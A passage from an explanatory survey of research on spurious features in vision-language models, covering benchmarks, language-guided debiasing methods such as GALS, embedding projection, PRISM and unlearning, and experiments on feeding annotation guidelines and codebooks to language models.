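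The benchmark contains the 124 original pictures and the ten generated pictures with the feature for each, 1,364 questions in all. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on it, and on 1,240 ordinary questions from the same sources. Some of the results were:

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
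| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original pictures, partly because every question was one that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o's own score of 15.3% therefore measures little more than how often it changes its answer. The other models' low scores are more informative because they show that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. GPT-4o came third on the generated pictures. Every model was at least 30 points less accurate on these than on ordinary questions, but selection probably widened this gap too, because the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4o or one of two other models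 did much worse with the feature than without it.

Some of the 124 cases fit the idea of a spurious feature only loosely. Mistaking a mannequin for a real person, for example, could be a plain failure of perception. But the two largest categories, about 70% of the cases, are close to the Waterbirds problem. In one, the model responds to the most prominent thing in the picture instead of what the question is about. In the other, it relies on an object that usually accompanies the answer, such as ski poles held by someone who is only walking.

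### Warning the model

Because these models can read instructions, a user can warn them about spurious features. In one prompt, Yang and colleagues warned the models of spurious features associated with some of the options, without naming the feature in question. They asked the models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them. For comparison, they also asked the models to think step by step without a warning.

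| Model | Questions | Direct answer | Step by step | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | Generated | 42.9% | 48.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 80.5% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Original | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Generated | 29.8% | 38.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Ordinary | 69.6% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Original | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |
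| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Generated | 41.8% | 48.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ordinary | 70.2% | 74.7% | 72.2% |

Yang and colleagues call the improvement moderate and doubt that prompting alone can solve the problem. The remaining gap supports their caution, since all three models still scored at least 15 points lower than on ordinary questions. But a general warning raised accuracy on the original pictures by 14 to 26 points, and most of that gain did not come from longer reasoning. The models were also not simply rejecting the most tempting option, because that would have lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions, which changed by no more than two points.

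The size of the effect is less certain, because Llama's score on the generated pictures with the direct prompt was 42.6% in the main evaluation but only 29.8% in this one. Its score with the warning was 23 points above the lower figure but only 10 points above the higher one.

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures helped more, even with kinds of spurious features that were not in the training set, but it made the models worse at ordinary questions.

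### Multimodal models in 2026

More recent small models still depend on context even when the question names the object to look for. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* tested whether models could detect if a named object was in a picture. The test set had four groups, based on whether the object was present and whether the picture contained things that usually accompany it. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average accuracy of 62.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 46.3%, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.8% and 47.5%. In a further test on pictures that showed the object's usual surroundings without the object, the unmodified baseline falsely detected it 56% to 65% of the time.

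The question "Is there a dog in the image?" is unambiguous, so a vague description did not cause these errors. However, the researchers built the test to expose reliance on context, and the same two Qwen models scored 79% to 80% on a more ordinary test of whether an object was present. Both are also small models that anyone can download, so their results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026.

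Asadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that frontier models readily described images they had not been given and did strikingly well on general and medical image benchmarks without any images. One model ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. A high score on an image benchmark can therefore come from clues in the questions, and a model that answers correctly may have used neither the object in the image nor its background.

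The wording of the prompt also affected scores. The models scored markedly lower when they were told that there was no image and asked to guess than when the prompt let them assume an image was there.

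## Using language to keep image classifiers off misleading features

Language-guided debiasing uses words to reduce a vision model's reliance on spurious features, such as the background in photos of birds. CLIP cannot follow an instruction to ignore the background, but it can often locate the bird, and some methods use that location to train an ordinary image classifier. Other methods change CLIP's embeddings, using a phrase about the background to work out what to remove.

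### Pointing a classifier at the bird

Petryk and colleagues call their method GALS, short for "Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification". It starts from a phrase that applies to every picture in Waterbirds, such as "a photo of a bird". The labels separate waterbirds from landbirds, and the phrase only indicates where in the picture the difference should lie.

The first step is grounding, which means linking a word or phrase to the part of an image it refers to. CLIP scores how well the phrase matches a picture, and GradCAM traces which regions raised the score. This produces a saliency map, a 7 by 7 grid of values between 0 and 1, which Petryk and colleagues enlarge to the size of the picture. Nobody has to outline the birds by hand, and because they make the maps once, before training, the finished classifier does not need CLIP.

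A ResNet-50 then trains on the labelled pictures with this loss:

loss = −(1/m) Σ log p_i + (λ/m) Σ |dy/dx_i × (1 − A_i)|

Both sums run over the m pictures in a training batch. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which grows as p_i, the probability the classifier gives to picture i's correct label, falls. In the second term, x_i is picture i and A_i is its saliency map. The input gradient, dy/dx_i, measures how much the classifier's output y would change if each pixel changed slightly. The factor 1 − A_i is close to 1 where CLIP detected no bird and close to 0 where it detected one.

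Suppose a bamboo pixel has a saliency of 0.1, a feather pixel has a saliency of 0.9, and both have a gradient of 0.002. The bamboo pixel adds 0.0018 to the penalty, nine times the 0.0002 added by the feather pixel. λ is the penalty's weight, which Petryk and colleagues set to 10,000 for classifying birds. In Waterbirds-100%, a bird classifier and a background classifier can both bring the first term close to zero, but the second term is smaller for the bird classifier.

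| Method | Waterbirds-95%, average | Waterbirds-95%, worst group | Waterbirds-100%, average | Waterbirds-100%, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 73.2% | 43.5% | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 86.9% | 73.1% | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| Attention branch network | 86.0% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| GALS | 89.1% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 56.7% |

The attention branch network learns its own attention map from the pictures and labels, without any text. On Waterbirds-100%, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of the trained networks other than GALS, which beat it by 15.2 points. GALS also beat zero-shot CLIP, the model used to guide it, by 13.3 points, but still misclassified more than 40% of the pictures in its worst group.

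Petryk and colleagues checked whether the classifiers were now using the bird by applying a separate explanation method that finds the most influential spot in each picture. That spot was on the bird in 59% of the Waterbirds-100% test pictures with GALS, up from 46% with ordinary training. It was on the bird in only about 26% with the attention branch network, even though that network was more accurate than the ordinarily trained classifier. The measure is therefore a loose guide to what a classifier relies on.

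The gains were smaller on two sets of ordinary photographs. On one, the classifier had to tell apart five kinds of red meat in cluttered pictures, some of which were mislabeled. GALS, guided by the phrase "a photo of meat", scored 71.2%, compared with 69.4% for the attention branch network and 67.4% for ordinary training.

The other dataset contained photographs of people labeled by apparent gender, with surroundings as a possible spurious feature. GALS raised the share of women classified correctly from 66.8% to 74.2%. It also raised the share of men misclassified as women from 6.2% to 11.8%, so part of the better balance came from new errors. A network that simply gave more weight to the rarer class made about as many errors on men but classified only 68.0% of the women correctly.

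### The same pictures with another phrase

Petryk and colleagues also ran a version of the swap test described earlier. They kept the Waterbirds-100% training set, replaced the bird phrases with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", and scored the network on distinguishing land from water. Worst-group accuracy was 72.9% with ordinary training and 80.2% with the new phrases. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points to 89.0%.

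The phrase had a larger effect than these gains suggest. In half of the test groups, any answer that is right for the bird task is wrong for the background task, so one network's average scores on the two tasks can add up to at most 150%. The networks guided by "bird" scored 79.7% on birds, so they could have scored at most 70.3% on backgrounds. The networks guided by "landscape" scored 89.0% on backgrounds.

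However, the phrase was not the only thing that changed. Petryk and colleagues also lowered λ from 10,000 to 1,000 for the background task and relabelled the validation pictures to match it. The validation labels seem to have mattered even without guidance. The unguided networks scored 69.8% on birds and 86.8% on backgrounds. These scores add up to more than 150%, which would be impossible if the same networks had been scored on both tasks. Yet the training pictures and listed settings were identical, and the bird scores varied by only about two points between runs. Most likely, the researchers used the validation set to choose which version of each network to keep.

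Half of those validation pictures don't follow the usual pairing of bird and background. They influenced the choice of λ and the learning rates, so labelled disambiguating examples contributed to the result along with the text. A designer with only confounded pictures could not have made the same choices.

### Where a saliency map cannot help

GALS can only separate features that occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of classifying people by age when race is the spurious feature. Both are visible in the same face, so no map can include one without the other.

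The method also fails when CLIP cannot locate what the phrase describes. In some images of crowded plates, CLIP highlighted something other than the meat, and so did the classifier trained on its maps. Phrases that combine several objects, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table", are also difficult. CLIP may pass on its own associations too. Because it links "waterbird" with water, a map for "waterbird" might well highlight the lake, so the broader word "bird" is safer.

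A designer who already suspects the background can use CLIP to identify it instead. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, had CLIP sort the training pictures with captions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Together with the class labels, this assigns each picture to one of the four Waterbirds groups without human annotation. They then gave more weight to small groups and to those the model found difficult:

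weight of group g ∝ (1/N_g) × exp[η × (1 − p̄_g)]

Here N_g is the number of pictures in the group, p̄_g is the average probability the model gives to their correct labels, and η controls how much extra weight difficult groups get. Training changes only a few vectors placed before the class name in the caption and leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged.

CLIP often got the backgrounds wrong. In one of the four groups, the larger version that Jiang and colleagues used identified only 72.0% of them correctly. Yet the final worst-group accuracy was 86.5%, close to the 87.4% of a method that trained with the true backgrounds, and far above the 58.4% of the same kind of prompt training without reweighting. CLIP's labels were evidently accurate enough to find most of the pictures that needed more weight. But reweighting can only help if the training data contains such pictures. Waterbirds-100% has no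 waterbirds on land, so that group would contain only pictures that CLIP had put there by mistake.

### Removing a direction from an embedding

A zero-shot classifier has no training pictures to reweight, so *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) edits the captions' embeddings instead. The method starts with prompts that describe only the spurious feature, such as a land or water background. The embedding of such a prompt gives a direction, a, which the method aims to remove from a class caption's embedding, z.

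To do so, they subtract some multiple c of a, chosen so that the result has no component along a:

(z − c × a) · a = 0

If a has length 1, this gives c = z · a, and the edited embedding is z′ = z − (z · a) × a. With several prompts, their embeddings form the columns of a matrix A, and the same reasoning gives the projection matrix

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves an embedding unchanged. The rest subtracts the closest approximation to z that a combination of the prompts can produce.

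In this invented two-dimensional example, the first number represents the background, positive for water and negative for land. The second represents the bird, positive for a waterbird and negative for a landbird.

| Embedding | Before projection | After projection and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Caption "waterbird" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Caption "landbird" | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |
| Picture of a gull in a bamboo forest | (−0.8, 0.6) | unchanged |
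| Cosine of picture and "waterbird" | −0.28 | 0.6 |
| Cosine of picture and "landbird" | 0.28 | −0.6 |

The background direction is (1, 0). The gull's picture is closer to "landbird" before the projection and closer to "waterbird" after it. The picture's embedding doesn't need to change, because the zero in the first position of an edited caption removes the effect of the picture's first value.

The example works because the prompt captures only the background. If the background prompt's embedding had been (0.8, 0.6), the projection would have reduced the waterbird caption's embedding to (0, 0), removing the class along with the background.

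Real prompts are imprecise in this way, and the plain projection had mixed results. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 48.1%. On CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour in celebrity portraits and the spurious feature is gender, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%.

Chuang and colleagues therefore added a calibration step that uses pairs of captions with the same class and different spurious features, such as a landbird with a land background and a landbird with a water background. The difference between the two embeddings, z_i − z_j, shows how an embedding moves when only the background changes. For a set S of such pairs, the calibrated matrix is

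P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ)⁻¹

Here λ sets the strength of the calibration and is unrelated to the λ in GALS. For a single pair whose embeddings differ by a distance d, the added factor shrinks any component along that difference to 1/(1 + λd²) of its size. With λ = 1,000 and d = 0.1, that is one eleventh. Calibration raised worst-group accuracy to 74.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA, and average accuracy was slightly above zero-shot CLIP's on both.

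Some later methods also edit the image side. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) describes one, TIE, which shifts image embeddings along directions taken from spurious prompts, and notes that TIE assumes the spurious feature of each test image is known. *BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) suppresses background activity in the images while re-centring the class embeddings. It reports higher average and worst-group accuracy than earlier test-time correction methods.

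### Removing less

If a projection removes the embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" to reduce gender bias, it also removes much of "doctor". *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using the difference between the two embeddings, in which the shared content largely cancels out. An edited embedding at right angles to this difference is equally similar to both captions.

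They also remove only part of the gender component. Removing all of it would eliminate the gender information but move the embedding furthest from its original meaning, which lowers its cosine similarity to the original the most. Their formula balances the two by making the fraction of the gender component that remains equal to the fraction of that maximum drop in similarity that the edit causes. For example, if an embedding of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along the gender direction and 0.8 in other directions, complete removal would lower the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.8. The formula leaves a gender component of 0.24, which is 40% of the original, and a cosine similarity of 0.92, which is 40% of the maximum drop. It needs no training or tuning.

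In image search on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the over-represented gender was about 23% more common in the top 1,000 results than in the whole collection before the edit, and about 13% more common after it. The edit lowered the share of searches that returned the right picture in the first five results from 91.0% to 90.4%, while the plain projection lowered it to 84.4%.

The gain in classification was smaller. On CelebA, for the hair colour with the larger gap, the average accuracy gap between groups defined by gender and age fell from 45.0 to 40.1 points. Someone also has to name the groups, and the mathematical guarantee covers similarity between embeddings, so accuracy on a particular task could still fall.

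### Scenes that exist only in text

The prompts so far require a person to know which feature is spurious. In PRISM, Molahasani and colleagues instead use a language model to identify such features. Given the class names, the model lists features that might be spuriously associated with them and writes short scene descriptions in which class and feature vary independently. For example, it might describe a waterbird in a forest, a combination that never appears in the Waterbirds-100% training set.

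PRISM then learns a projection from these descriptions alone. Its loss has two parts:

- For two descriptions with the same class and different surroundings, the loss is 1 minus the cosine of their projected embeddings, which draws them together.
- For two descriptions with different classes and the same surroundings, it is the amount by which the cosine exceeds a margin, which pushes them apart until they reach the margin.

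PRISM raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 84.2% with the larger CLIP model, and average accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6%. With the ResNet-50 version, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.3% to 70.2%. Molahasani and colleagues call PRISM data-free because it trains without images, but worst-group accuracy depended on the margin and the number of descriptions, and choosing these well requires labelled images.

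The choice of language model mattered even more. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% when GPT-4o supplied the descriptions, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. CLIP alone scored 72.8%, so two of the five language models tested made the classifier worse.

Using text in place of missing pictures assumes that a change of scene moves text embeddings and image embeddings in similar ways. Chuang and colleagues provide some evidence that edits to text embeddings at least carry over to new words. They calibrated a matrix on 80 professions and applied it to 20 others. For those 20, the average distance between the male and female versions of a caption fell from 0.54 to 0.16, almost as much as for the original 80. A similar matrix, built from animal names with land and water backgrounds, led the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw waterbirds on land as well as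 on water. Such pictures could fill the empty groups in a confounded training set, but Chuang and colleagues did not train a classifier on them.

### Two spurious features at once

PRISM's results look weaker in a later comparison. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues ran several debiasing methods on the same CLIP model and tuned the settings of each. PRISM reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 39.6% for zero-shot CLIP and the 84.2% originally reported for PRISM. They used a version of CLIP that takes larger images, which may account for part of the difference.

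They also tested the methods on UrbanCars, where the task is to sort vehicles into two classes. Two features are spurious in this dataset, the background and an object that someone has added to the picture. These are the accuracies on the worst group in which both features point to the wrong class:

| Classifier | CLIP's own embeddings | PRISM, features named by a language model | PRISM, true features named |
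|---|---|---|---|
| Compares pictures with captions | 0.0% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Linear classifier trained on labelled pictures | 38.7% | 3.2% | 17.7% |

The language model was unlikely to predict the added object, because the object came from how the dataset was made and not from any pattern in the world. Naming the true features helped both classifiers, but it was not enough for the trained classifier, which still did much worse with PRISM than without it.

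Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two features overlap in CLIP's embeddings, where their text directions have a cosine of 0.58. Removing one would leave part of the other, which the classifier would then rely on. This cannot be the full explanation, because a simpler variant of PRISM projects out all the named directions at once and also fell short, at 21.0%. The text directions may miss part of how backgrounds and objects appear in pictures, or include part of what distinguishes the vehicles.

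Their own method doesn't use language. It finds pairs of training pictures from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared a background, an added object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method learns a transformation that moves these pairs apart, and accuracy in the worst group rose to 81.2%.

This works because some training pictures break the pattern. In Waterbirds-100%, landbirds and waterbirds never share a background type, so there would be no such pairs to find, but text can still describe the missing combination.

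### Finding a bias that nobody has named

Words can also help to discover a spurious feature. Parent and colleagues describe Domino, a method that finds groups of images on which a classifier does badly, then uses an embedding space shared by images and text to find words that describe them, such as "birds in a forest". This requires a task with correct answers and test images on which the classifier fails, so held-out images from Waterbirds-100% would not expose a classifier that relies on the background.

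Parent and colleagues' own method, SPELUNKA, needs no labels or examples of errors. An image-captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects, settings and expressions from the captions and merges synonyms. The method then counts these items in the top results for a search word and in the whole collection. They used these counts to find the link between "person" and smiling.

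The captioning model may be biased too, and Parent and colleagues show when this does not matter. Suppose it mentions a smile in a share α of the pictures that contain one and in a share β of those that do not. Then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

If smiles are actually 20 points more common in the top results, and α and β are 0.7 and 0.1, the expected observed difference is 12 points. This is smaller than the true difference but has the same sign, and the sign will always match when α is larger than β.

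The proof assumes that α and β are the same in the top results as in the rest of the collection. If the captioning model detected smiles more often in close-up portraits, and the search model ranked such portraits highly, the method could report a preference for smiling that was really a preference for close-ups. But Parent and colleagues got similar results with other captioning models, which makes an error specific to one model less likely.

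The projection methods can use a feature once it has a name. When Parent and colleagues searched the face photographs for "good", smiling faces were again over-represented, and projecting out the direction for smiling brought their share of the results back in line with their share of the whole collection. A person still has to decide which associations are spurious. In the SpuriVerse study, human reviewers rejected most of GPT-4o's suggestions.

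### Unlearning an association

Unlearning trains the model further to remove something it has learned, whereas the embedding methods leave CLIP's encoders unchanged. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* uses two sets of pictures for this training. The "retain" set shows an object without its usual surroundings, and the "forget" set shows the surroundings without the object. In the version that generally worked best, a language model proposes things that often accompany the object, and a detector finds pictures that contain them.

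Training rewards correct answers on the retain set and penalizes the model for detecting the absent object in the forget set. The penalty shrinks as the model's confidence in that answer falls below its original level, so training largely stops weakening the association once it is weak.

On Waterbirds, unlearning raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 79.6%, while average accuracy stayed at about 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning on data from the same source raised worst-group accuracy to 77.1%. Most of the worst-group gain therefore did not require unlearning, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy to 81.3%.

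The method also works on models that answer questions about pictures. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's worst-group accuracy at detecting named objects from 46.3% to 62.8%. On pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings but not the object itself, the rate of false detections fell from more than half to between 12% and 23%.

These gains require more than editing an embedding. Every version needs fine-tuning, along with object masks, altered pictures or a detector. The methods may work less well when an object is hard to separate from its surroundings. The training introduced few new errors. On one benchmark of spurious features, the language-and-vision model LLaVA-1.6-7B corrected 464 of its 2,400 answers after training and got 18 wrong that had been right. Across the benchmarks, the new errors mostly involved objects that were small, distant, partly hidden or otherwise unclear, where the surroundings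 may have been useful evidence.

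## Annotation guidelines as prompts for language models

Most of the texts in the experiments so far were short, such as a class name, a phrase about birds, or a sentence or two of instruction. Professional annotators work from longer documents, because two experts can agree on what a word means and still label the same passage differently. Several groups have put these documents into language model prompts with little or no change.

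### What guidelines add to a label name

The NCBI Disease Corpus consists of 793 biomedical abstracts in which experts marked every mention of a disease. An annotator told only to mark diseases would not know whether a tumour is a disease or a sign of one, whether "breast cancer" counts in "breast cancer families", or whether "breast and ovarian cancer" is one mention or two. The corpus's guidelines settle such questions with rules about scope (what counts), borderline cases, exceptions, and span boundaries (where a mention starts and ends).

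One example in the guidelines is the sentence "Diastrophic dysplasia is an autosomal recessive disease." Many readers would mark only the first two words. Under the guidelines, both "Diastrophic dysplasia" and "autosomal recessive disease" count, the first as a Specific Disease and the second as a Disease Class, which is a family of diseases. The word "an" stays out because annotators mark the shortest span that expresses the disease. Here is how some other phrases fare:

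| Phrase | Correct annotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families" | Modifier | A disease name that modifies another noun has its own category |
| "breast and ovarian cancer" | one Composite Mention | Several diseases that share a word form a single span |
| "syndrome" on its own | none | General terms do not count |
| "tumor" on its own | a disease mention | "Cancer" and "tumor" are exceptions to the rule on general terms |
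| "tumorigenesis" | none | It is a biological process |

Medical knowledge is not enough to guess all of this. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) explain in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* that the experts based the corpus's scope partly on MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary that treats "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms. MeSH also abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as DM, because MD already stood for muscular dystrophy. GPT-4o tended to miss both "tumor" and "DM", although they are among the most common mentions in the corpus.

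### Guidelines in the prompt

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) measured how much it helps to include annotation guidelines in a model's prompt. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model on 100 abstracts from each of three biomedical datasets: NCBI Disease, BC5CDR (labeled for chemicals and diseases) and BioRED (six labels, including genes and species). The basic prompt listed the labels and the output format, and the longer one added the original guidelines.

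The score is F1, which combines two measures:

precision = correct mentions / mentions the model marked

recall = correct mentions / mentions the experts marked

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The experts had marked 791 mentions in the NCBI abstracts. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 found 378 of them, for a recall of 0.48, a precision of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.46. A mention counts only if its first character, last character and label all match, so marking one word too many produces both a wrong mention and a missed one.

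| Dataset | Model | Basic prompt | With guidelines | With refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
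| BioRED | Gemini | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Guidelines helped in all nine cases, but far more on NCBI Disease than elsewhere. This is partly because the models started lower there and had more to gain, but the guidelines also closed a larger share of the gap between each model's basic score and a perfect one. For GPT-5, they closed half of the gap on NCBI Disease, a quarter on BC5CDR and less than a tenth on BioRED. Gemini and DeepSeek also closed the largest share on NCBI Disease.

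A likely reason is that the NCBI labels follow conventions specific to that dataset. "Chemical" and "disease" have roughly their ordinary meanings, but nobody could know without the guidelines that "breast cancer" is sometimes a Modifier. With only three datasets, though, it is hard to rule out that the NCBI guidelines were just better written.

Conventions about which words to mark matter, as well as those about categories. When Kim, Islamaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o the NCBI guidelines, its F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.46. When they ignored the category and scored only whether GPT-4o marked the right words, F1 rose by the same amount, from 0.57 to 0.67. Almost all of that second gain came from precision, which rose from 0.59 to 0.82. So the guidelines mainly stopped GPT-4o from marking phrases, or parts of phrases, that the experts had left unmarked.

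Kim, Kim and Aizawa also expected that following guidelines would require reasoning, since an annotator has to apply general rules to particular sentences. With guidelines in the prompt, models that reasoned at length beat versions that reasoned little or not at all in all nine comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.26. But reasoning also helped in seven of nine comparisons with the basic prompt, which had no guidelines. Gemini gained more from reasoning with the guidelines than without them on every dataset, while GPT-5 gained slightly less with them. The results therefore show that reasoning models are better annotators, but that reasoning helps with the guidelines in particular for only some of them.

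Small models may not benefit from long guidelines. In pilot runs, Llama 3 8B scored 0.10 with the basic prompt and 0.07 with the guidelines.

### Refining guidelines from a few labelled examples

New human annotators usually label a few practice documents and then discuss their mistakes with a supervisor, who may clarify the guidelines as a result. Kim, Kim and Aizawa automated this with ten labelled abstracts per dataset:

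1. The model annotates the ten abstracts with the current guidelines.
2. A program compares the result with the experts' labels and picks the most frequent kind of error, such as Disease Class mentions that the model missed.
3. The model compares these errors with similar cases it got right, and describes what sets them apart.
4. It turns the description into one general rule of the form "if …, then …, except …".
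5. It writes the rule into the guidelines, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when F1 on the ten abstracts reaches 0.9 or a revision brings no improvement. In the second case, the researchers discard the last revision.

In the first round on NCBI Disease, GPT-5 missed conditions in lists of a patient's features, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". It then added a rule to the guidelines that each item in such a list is a Disease Class. Missed mentions of this kind fell from seven to one, and five errors of a different kind disappeared. But in a description of Wilson's disease, the revised guidelines also led GPT-5 to mark "copper accumulation", which neither it nor the experts had previously marked.

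On the 100 test abstracts, refinement mostly raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03. The exception was GPT-5 on BioRED, which gained 0.05, more than twice its gain from the original guidelines. Gemini's gains were statistically significant on all three datasets, GPT-5's only on BioRED, and DeepSeek's on none. Kim, Kim and Aizawa estimate that the most expensive of these loops cost about four dollars.

This procedure resembles imitative generalization, except that the model, not a person, judges whether the text is plausible, and it has only ten abstracts to judge from. If all the lists in those abstracts contained diseases, the model would have had no evidence that a rule was too broad. This may be what happened with "copper accumulation".

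Kim, Islamaj and colleagues ran a similar procedure with GPT-4o and five abstracts. Automatic revision raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.50, and revision by a human expert who read the model's error report raised it to 0.58. The expert's version scored much higher than the automatic one on Modifiers (0.51 against 0.12) but lower on Composite Mentions (0.07 against 0.24), so even an expert can improve results on one rule while making them worse on another.

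### When the definition contradicts the label

A rise in F1 shows that guidelines contain something useful, but it doesn't show that a model would follow them when they conflict with how it would otherwise interpret the label. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2023) tested this by mixing up the definitions. The models sorted sentences from chemistry papers into five categories, such as "method" and "conclusion", and sentences from company reports by the kind of resource they described, such as "human" or "natural". The prompt contained a short definition of each category and no worked examples.

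Correct definitions helped a little. Without them, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points on the chemistry papers and 8.2 on the company reports. Fonseca and Cohen then gave every label the definition of another and counted how often the answers still matched the ordinary meaning of the labels. A model that followed the new definitions should have scored much lower. The versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored about the same as before, so they were relying on the label names. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their answers. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, behaved like the small models, so size alone was not enough to make a model follow the definitions.

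Even GPT-3.5 followed some swapped definitions much more often than others. It followed the definition about 90% of the time when the label "manufactured" had the definition of natural resources, but about 7% of the time when "conclusion" had the definition of a result.

The familiar label seems to cause the difficulty. Fonseca and Cohen also replaced the labels with invented words such as "Snizzlewump" and kept the correct definitions. The largest models did about as well as with the real labels, which they could only do by using the definitions. When the invented labels had no definitions, GPT-3.5 declined to classify more than half of the sentences, while the open models always picked a meaningless label.

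The same experiments suggest that agreement with human annotators is an unreliable test of whether a model follows instructions, because the model may already share the annotators' assumptions. On the company reports, the annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.42 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The smallest Llama 2 agreed with them at 0.43, although it had not followed the swapped definitions. With the annotators' own guidelines, its agreement rose to 0.46 and GPT-4's rose from 0.45 to 0.50. Yet swapping definitions had less effect with these guidelines than with the short definitions, and Fonseca and Cohen conclude that the models tended to rely on their prior knowledge of finance.

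Social scientists define concepts in documents called codebooks, and two codebooks may define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that one project on protests counts rallies in support of a person, while another excludes them. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, a fight between two crowds is a riot, but a fight between a crowd and the police is a violent political demonstration. If a model applies its own definition of a riot instead of the codebook's, the resulting statistics won't measure what the researcher defined.

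Halterman and Keith put whole codebooks into the prompts of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the Pakistan data, which has 12 categories, the models' F1 was 0.53 and 0.57. On party manifestos, which have 142, it was 0.15 and 0.19. Three further tests on the Pakistan data examined whether the models were using the text:

- **An arbitrary exclusion.** A note in the codebook ruled out a category for any document that mentioned an elephant, and a sentence about elephants went into the document. Only the two together should change the answer. To pass, a model had to be right with both additions, with either one alone and with neither.
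- **Generic labels.** Names such as LABEL_1 replaced the real ones, so that only the definitions carried any meaning.
- **Swapped labels.** Each definition received the name of another category.

Both models did poorly on the first test and got worse when the labels were generic or swapped. In a separate experiment, Mistral did better with labels alone than with labels and one-sentence definitions. It also labelled a passage in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook entry for welfare excluded education.

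These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones follow unusual instructions far more often, judging by scores on Inverse IFEval. The tests are still useful because researchers can run them on any model and codebook. Some, such as checking whether answers change when the categories are reordered, don't need labelled data.

### Models trained to follow guidelines

Halterman and Keith also fine-tuned both models on thousands of labelled documents, with the codebook in every prompt. Mistral's F1 on the Pakistan data rose from 0.53 to 0.82. This makes Mistral more useful for this codebook, but it isn't evidence that the model follows codebooks better, because the codebook was the same in every training record and the model could have learned to assign the labels without using it.

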